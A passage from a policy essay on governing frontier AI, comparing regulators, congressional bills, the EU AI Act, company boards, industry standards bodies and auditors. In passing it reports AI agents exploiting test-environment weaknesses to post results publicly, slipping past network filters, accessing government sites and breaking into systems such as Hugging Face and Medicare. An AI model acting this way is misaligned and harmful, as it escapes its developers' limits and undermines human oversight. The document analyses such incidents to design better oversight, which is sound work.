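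An agency can also protect a policy from the legislators who chose it. A Congress that passes strict AI rules after an accident may want to relax them two years later, when people have forgotten the accident and a popular new model is waiting for approval. Officials who do not face re-election can refuse to relax the rules, but only if politicians cannot easily punish them.

### What makes an agency independent?

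Fixed, staggered terms slow political control. Suppose five commissioners serve five-year terms, and one term ends each June. A president who takes office in January has to wait almost two and a half years to appoint a majority. With the power to dismiss commissioners at will, the president could empty all five seats in a day, although the Senate would still have to confirm replacements. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore removed most of the protection that fixed terms gave American agencies.

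Independent funding protects an agency from legislators who want to weaken it by cutting its budget. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority funded by fees from the companies it licenses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Fees provide this protection only if the agency can spend them without congressional approval.

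A narrow mandate makes it easier to tell when officials have exceeded their powers, but it can leave gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

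Court review lets a judge annul decisions that break the law or ignore the evidence. In the United States, it works better against action than against inaction. A company can sue an agency that blocks its product, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. People who think a regulator has been too lenient therefore find it much harder to sue.

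### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power in the United States and keep it safe. Critics thought that promoting the industry was distorting the commission's work on safety. In 1974 Congress split the agency and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the statute, the president may dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Fees from the industry cover most of the budget, but Congress decides how much the commission may spend.

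The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more independent than its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, but not very quick. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, its five members struggled to direct the response together. A presidential inquiry recommended replacing them with a single administrator. President Carter kept all five and left general policy to them as a group, but in 1980 he gave the chair sole authority to act in an emergency at a particular plant. The chair had to report to the others afterwards.

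The commission has since shown that it can be strict. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, about a week after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. But it has also been too accommodating. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted more time, and the commission let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. Its own inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Nobody had dismissed a commissioner or cut the budget, but formal independence from politicians did not stop the staff from giving too much weight to the company's costs.

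Political control has grown since 2025. That February, President Trump told independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If it misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect for the review. In June he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. After a resignation that summer, the commission had three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions.

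The government had a case for going faster. Trump noted in his order that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. High building costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that decline, but slow reviews also contributed. The commission can also work faster than it used to. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally planned.

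A deadline alone need not bias a review, since officials can meet it by rejecting the application. A deadline is more worrying when officials also know that the president, who can dismiss them, wants many more reactors. A quick approval is then the safest choice for their careers. Serious accidents are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether faster reviews miss more dangers.

### Approval, blocking and reporting

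A regulator of frontier AI could have the power to approve models before release, to block them after testing, or only to receive reports. These powers differ most when the regulator does nothing, because a model that needs approval then stays unreleased, while under the other two powers the developer can release it.

| Power | Who must act | Delay before release | If the regulator does nothing |
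|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The company applies and the regulator must agree | As long as the review takes | The model stays unreleased |
| Power to block after testing | The regulator must object | The length of the tests | The company can release the model |
| Reporting duties alone | The company must report, and somebody else must respond | None | The company can release the model |

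Suppose AI companies finish 30 frontier models a year, and a team of evaluators needs 30 days to review each one. Two teams can review about 24 a year. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous and that a review catches 70 per cent of those. Over ten years, companies would finish 30 dangerous models. If companies can release any model the regulator hasn't blocked, the 60 models it has no time to review go out anyway, and about 13 of the dangerous ones reach the public. If every model needs approval before release, about 7 do, but after ten years 60 models would be waiting for review, and a new one would wait about two and a half years.

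A third team would clear the queue. Under either power, about 9 dangerous models would then get through, all after passing a review. Approval is therefore safer than a power to block mainly when the regulator cannot keep up, which is also when companies will complain most. Legislators could respond by letting a company ask a court to order a decision by a set date. This would be better than automatically approving a model when its review is late, which would turn approval into a power to block.

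The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that one proposed requirement for testing before release would be effective only to the extent that the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a network of private assessors. But the workload may grow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If each review took 60 days instead of 30, the regulator would need five teams to keep up with 30 models a year.

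Requiring approval also gives a government the most leverage over companies. A president who disliked a developer could leave its application unanswered, whereas someone has to sign a blocking order and give a reason for it.

Reporting duties are the easiest to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Tam's *United States* notes that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026. Such a duty might have revealed the Medicare break-in sooner, but it would not have given anyone the authority to stop the agent.

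### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to create a frontier AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main power | Who tests the models |
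|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Federal safety standards, with power to block a release | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

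In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas, and that Congress should make every company accept them. He introduced his bill on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and placed companies in higher tiers if they had spent more on AI over the previous three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The original bill would have created an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license the outside assessors. The commerce secretary could have suspended or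 restricted a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

None of the three regulators would be as independent of the president as the nuclear commission was before 2025. The president nominates the commerce secretary and under secretaries, and can dismiss them at any time. A lower official could be even less secure. Under the June draft from which FRONTIER developed, the secretary would have appointed the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI currently has no statute of its own. The present commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so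 a later secretary could presumably close it.

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a protected budget in any of the bills. Without one, the regulator would compete with the rest of the department for money each year, and a Congress that disliked its decisions could fund only two teams when it needed three.

Choosing the Commerce Department also revives the problem that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The department exists largely to promote American business. Its secretary would have to decide whether to block a product from one of the country's most valuable companies, knowing that a foreign rival might sell a similar one. Commerce does have practical advantages, since CAISI is already there and a new agency would take time to build.

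The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency power to halt models almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later, in September 2028 if the bill became law in March 2027. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to write standards and hire evaluators. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow only 90 days for its rules, but they would cover much less. During the 18 months, the secretary could stop a model within hours but would have few evaluators inside the companies to determine whether it was dangerous. The dispute over Fable 5 suggests how that could go wrong.

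The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined similar legislation, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. A 90-day wait would slow the fastest developers most. A company that needs 180 days to build each successor would go from about two generations a year to 1.4, while one that needs 30 would go from twelve to three. The wait would give a regulator time to test each model, but the regulator would have to find out what companies were doing internally, before any release.

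The draft's one safeguard against a passive regulator would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a victim could sue even if the government had done nothing. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent another break-in, but it is a much weaker defence against extinction because no victims would survive to sue.

### Appeals and the role of judges

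*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises strong government oversight with "due process". An American company can usually challenge a final order in court under general administrative law, unless a statute provides otherwise. The order normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and it would first have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's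 control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading AI companies have recently disclosed did that much damage.

Requiring a judge's approval first would make it harder for a secretary to use the power against a company out of favour. This need not take long, since federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But the department would need evidence before it could act, and the company would hold much of it. The draft partly deals with this by making outside evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A harm that doubled every three days could still double before the report arrived. As a compromise, the secretary could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it.

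### The review that already exists

The federal government already reviews some models before release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Taking part is voluntary, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before release.

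A company can formally skip the review or ignore its result, but it may not feel free to do so, because the government has already used export controls to suspend two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict another. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A statute would also prevent companies from opting out and require officials to follow rules that a court could enforce.

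The voluntary review is quick and did not need a vote in Congress. But a president can end it without a vote, so it is a poor way to protect people over several decades.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By comparison, the Washington Examiner reports that the June draft in the US House set a penalty of $1 million per violation, less than a day's income for a company that earns $500 million a year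 from AI.

The European Commission can block an AI model, but developers do not need its approval to sell one. They must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk", and the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The Commission must let a company respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

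No single national government can dismiss the European Commission, and EU treaties forbid its members to take instructions from governments. It is therefore better protected from political pressure than the US commerce secretary. But like the secretary, it has to promote the economy as well as regulate, and Congress separated those two jobs for nuclear power in 1974. The Commission's president has also called for deregulation.

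The Commission's best-known case so far, the incident report about the German wiki, involves the duty to report, not the power to recall a model or impose a fine. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these stronger powers. But it could stop withholding the dates of incident reports now, which would let outsiders tell whether companies are meeting their deadlines.

### One agency or several?

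The main argument for a single agency is that experts are scarce. A single agency also gives companies one set of rules and everybody one place to call in an emergency. If several agencies each had a veto, there would be more false alarms, as with the three reviewers. Anthropic's draft would prevent this by barring every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model.

A single agency gives lobbyists one target, and if it misjudges a danger, nobody else can act. Members of Congress have proposed several places to put AI oversight. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and a 2025 Senate bill would have required the Department of Energy to approve advanced AI systems before release, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would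 create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Technical merit may not settle the choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions.

Dividing power among federal departments would give different experts a say, but it would do little against pressure from a president who can dismiss every department head. States offer more protection, because their governors and attorneys general answer to different voters. New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

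That protection has limits. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Defying the White House did not end the career of the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, who then ran for the state Senate and beat the sitting senator in the primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

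Federal proposals earlier in 2026 would have overridden many state laws. The June House draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it overrode state laws so broadly. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

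All three December proposals would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place, so California could keep stricter rules even if a future commerce secretary stopped enforcing the federal ones. Courts would still have to decide which laws count as stronger. For example, a state law that made companies publish their full test results would give the public more information but might also help attackers, so a company could argue that it made people less safe. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by letting states demand reports, require audits and impose fines, while allowing only the federal regulator to halt a model nationwide.

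## Can companies and industry bodies police themselves?

While Congress debates a regulator, American AI companies still make most decisions about how to test their models and when to stop training them. The case for leaving these decisions to the companies rests on knowledge and speed. They employ many of the people who understand a model best, and their engineers can study it for months before outsiders have access. They can also halt a training run the day they suspect a problem, even if their evidence is too weak to convince a judge.

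Companies can sometimes police themselves. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had conflicting instructions about where to post a result. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment to post the result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A regulator that examined models only before their public release might never have learned of the problem.

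But developers do not always see the danger first. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to notice its agents accessing websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. The paper also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that nobody was adequately monitoring the tests of new models, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

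Those employees had the knowledge that the case for self-policing relies on, but not the authority to act on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while that can still change the outcome. They want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
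- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer would name a person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop. Someone should have used that power or tested it under independent observation, and if nobody has, the company should admit it. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the answer, but the questions are a fair test of any company.

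### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began as a non-profit and in 2019 created a company to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no power to remove its members.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

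A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere. It does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, because the review also found that the decision had not come from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The 2023 board explained very little, and staff might support directors who could point to a specific danger.

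In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and can still appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, most of the foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The attorneys general are a more independent check, because OpenAI made commitments to them that they can try to enforce.

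The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, a number designed to grow over time to a majority of the board. They could replace the chief executive only by first installing directors willing to do it. The trust also has a say in some of the company's riskiest release decisions. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic describes as a safeguard in case the arrangement fails.

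The trust has chosen directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025, but it has not had a public fight with management like the one at OpenAI, and nobody knows whether it would win. It would face the same pressure from staff and investors, which grows with the company's value. Görgen reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in a public share offering. At $2 trillion, a pause that reduced the company's value by 1 per cent would cost shareholders $20 billion.

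### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some work several times in 2026 without a board revolt. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

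On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

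These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work without a court order. The delay before pausing also shrank. OpenAI's August pause came more than two months after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, while the wider September pause came within five days of the incident that prompted it.

These examples are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. The August pause lasted two weeks, and the September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. A year-long pause would be much harder to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in eleven months Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing, many of which commit it for years. A rival could also overtake the company during a long pause, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its general promise to pause.

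Outsiders also had no good way to verify the pauses. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so it would judge its own readiness. Of Rosenbacke's four requirements, the August announcement had dates, a duration and a stop that the company had used, but not confirmation by an independent observer. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's data-centre records could have checked whether the computers were still training the model.

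Shelving a public release also does not limit how the company uses the model internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement to adopt four layers of control:

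1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

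The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes an acknowledgment that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

The first version had no deadlines. Officials met the companies again on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" for its board committee to have met. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are meant to check have to exist. That may be useful if they help the companies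 write demanding standards, but they would then be less independent when they judge the result.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests. One company might hire experts to attack its network controls for three months while another pays a consultancy to read its safety manual, and both could say they had complied.

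Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for what they reveal. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement without saying what they would be. A company that hired a good auditor and ignored the report would probably break no law, though falsely claiming to have hired an auditor might break existing laws against deceiving customers or investors.

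The final decision therefore rests with each company's board, and some boards can disagree with the chief executive more freely than others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so members of an independent committee set up to supervise him would depend on him for their seats.

The Accord still has some value. A written audit report makes it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing, and companies that already have teams and auditors could adapt more quickly to a future law. Requiring companies to publish a summary of each report, and their reasons for dismissing any auditor, would make the Accord much more useful with little added burden.

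### Who pays the examiner?

Several proposals would give the outside examiner more independence than the Accord does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work permanently inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that companies fund a new standards body, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would have companies buy their regulation from competing private firms. Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn Amodei's evaluators into supervisors who can stop dangerous work.

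| Examiner | Who pays | Who can dismiss or replace it | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the Accord | The company it examines | The company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | Not settled, but the government would oversee it | Not at first; later, a failed model could not go on sale in the United States |
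| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | The companies that choose them | A company can switch; the government can revoke a licence | Depends on the powers the government gives it |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisors | A fund that all participating companies pay into | Not the company they supervise | Yes, for a short list of actions |

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors can matter. Factories there had to pay for yearly pollution audits and could choose their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned by lot and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and they could later earn more for accuracy. The new system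 made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. But a second team could repeat some of an auditor's tests on a model, and that alone would make a careless or dishonest report riskier for the auditor.

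### An industry-funded regulator

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. His version would set benchmarks to identify frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and deception. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

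An industry-funded body could pay salaries that a government agency cannot match and buy enough computing power for large tests. It could revise the tests every few months without waiting for Congress. A coordinated slowdown would also remove each company's fear of falling behind if it stops alone. Competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law, so companies would need clear legal authority to slow down together, and somebody would have to decide when the danger justified it.

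According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred a stronger arrangement, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. But Kahn thinks the industry-funded body may be the most the Trump administration would accept. He cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to one.

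FINRA's record is mixed. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm that studied public records found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. If breaking the rules saves a firm $20 million a year and FINRA catches it once in five years, the fine has to exceed $100 million to make obeying them cheaper. Refusing to let a company release a model would be a much stronger penalty than most fines, which is a good reason to make the tests compulsory.

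Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members more board seats than industry members. That helps only if the public members stay independent, and their interests can change over time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, that companies pay for shared testing equipment, and that institutions with a record of serving the public carry out the tests.

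They also want companies to commit both money and access for several years. Companies now decide for each release which outsiders may examine a model. A well-funded examiner without access to a company's internal models would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Even a good American body would not cover all AI development abroad. Kahn notes that a foreign government could develop a dangerous model for its own military without needing permission to sell it in the United States.

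OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to design their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Görgen adds that Altman told employees the laboratories would have to create the body without the government, and that they planned to launch it by early 2027.

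Without the government, an AI industry body would lack FINRA's authority over its members. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, and the SEC can overturn FINRA's decisions. An AI company could leave a voluntary body whose decisions it disliked. The body's founders would also help decide how companies report incidents, which they should not do alone. OpenAI left the Medicare break-in off a list of incidents that it published with its own reporting rules, days after it had told the Australian government about the break-in.

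### Regulators that compete for clients

In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition gives the regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better ways to supervise companies. The government checks the regulators' results and can revoke the licence of any that are too lenient.

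Companies may instead look for the regulator most likely to approve their project. If a company can try three regulators and needs only one approval, its project is stopped only if all three refuse, as in the case where all three reviewers had to object and most of the dangerous projects got through. The government could prevent this by making companies disclose every refusal, or by assigning regulators at random, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would remove much of the competition for clients, but regulators could still compete for licences.

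The design works best where accidents are common enough to measure, as with self-driving cars. For extinction risks, the government would have to judge the regulators on near misses and on how well they find faults that officials have planted.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

Amodei cited bank supervision as a model for his embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan leaves out three things that make bank supervisors effective: the bank does not control the supervisors' pay, they can respond with increasingly strong measures, and the strongest measures can stop the bank from doing something. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator may see everything and publish a damning report, but the company can carry on.

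Their supervisors could prevent training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Because even a few days at each step could be too slow, Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend.

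A company could grant these powers by contract, without waiting for Congress. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house, which settled payments between them, examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. The power to stop could take effect only after an agreed number of competitors had signed, so that the first company to sign wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

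A contract is weakest when a lot of money is at stake, because the company may withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Insurers, investors and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a law. Even then, regulators may not use the powers the law gives them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

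Supervisors also need enough time to understand what they are approving. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a new generation of models and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every 90 days and one team reviews them in order, taking 120 days for each. The team will finish reviewing the fourth generation 210 days after it was ready, and by then the company will have finished the sixth. More teams would clear the backlog, but each review would still end 30 days after the next generation was ready.

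Rosenbacke and colleagues reject any fixed ratio because the gap does not measure danger directly. A review's speed does not determine its quality. They want companies to state in advance which tests they must finish, and which incidents they must investigate, before the next step. If the company in the example had to complete each review before starting the next generation, a generation would take 210 days instead of 90. Few companies would accept that delay while their rivals carried on, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would make the rule binding only through the shared contract.

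Any company could publish the two figures now. It might make them look better by starting to time the building work late or by defining the review narrowly, so an independent supervisor should eventually measure both times. Until then, the company should publish its definitions with the figures and announce any change to the definitions.

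## What can citizens' assemblies decide?

An auditor can check whether an AI company has stayed within a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit first. A citizens' assembly could let the public choose it without a national vote. So far, governments have used assemblies mainly for advice. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*, the OECD has recorded close to 800 bodies whose members governments chose by lot to recommend policies.

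### Two lotteries and several weekends

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. They first invite a large random sample of people, most of whom decline or never reply. They then draw a group from those who accept, matching it to the population in age, sex, education and region. If they write to 10,000 households and 4 per cent say yes, they have about 400 volunteers for 100 places.

The second lottery corrects only for traits that the organisers measure. If 30 per cent of the public is very worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, they will make up 46 per cent of the volunteers. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 avoided this problem by asking volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and matching the members to national opinion.

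Even a perfectly random assembly can differ from the public by chance. If half the public supports a rule, supporters will usually make up between 40 and 60 per cent of an assembly of 100. An assembly is therefore a poor way to settle a question on which the public is evenly split. Its advantage is that members have a reason to learn, because each casts one of about a hundred votes rather than one of millions.

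Members hear from experts and interest groups, question them, and talk in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. In the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, 150 people met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. The process took about 14 months from President Macron's announcement of the convention in April 2019.

### Can a lobby capture an assembly?

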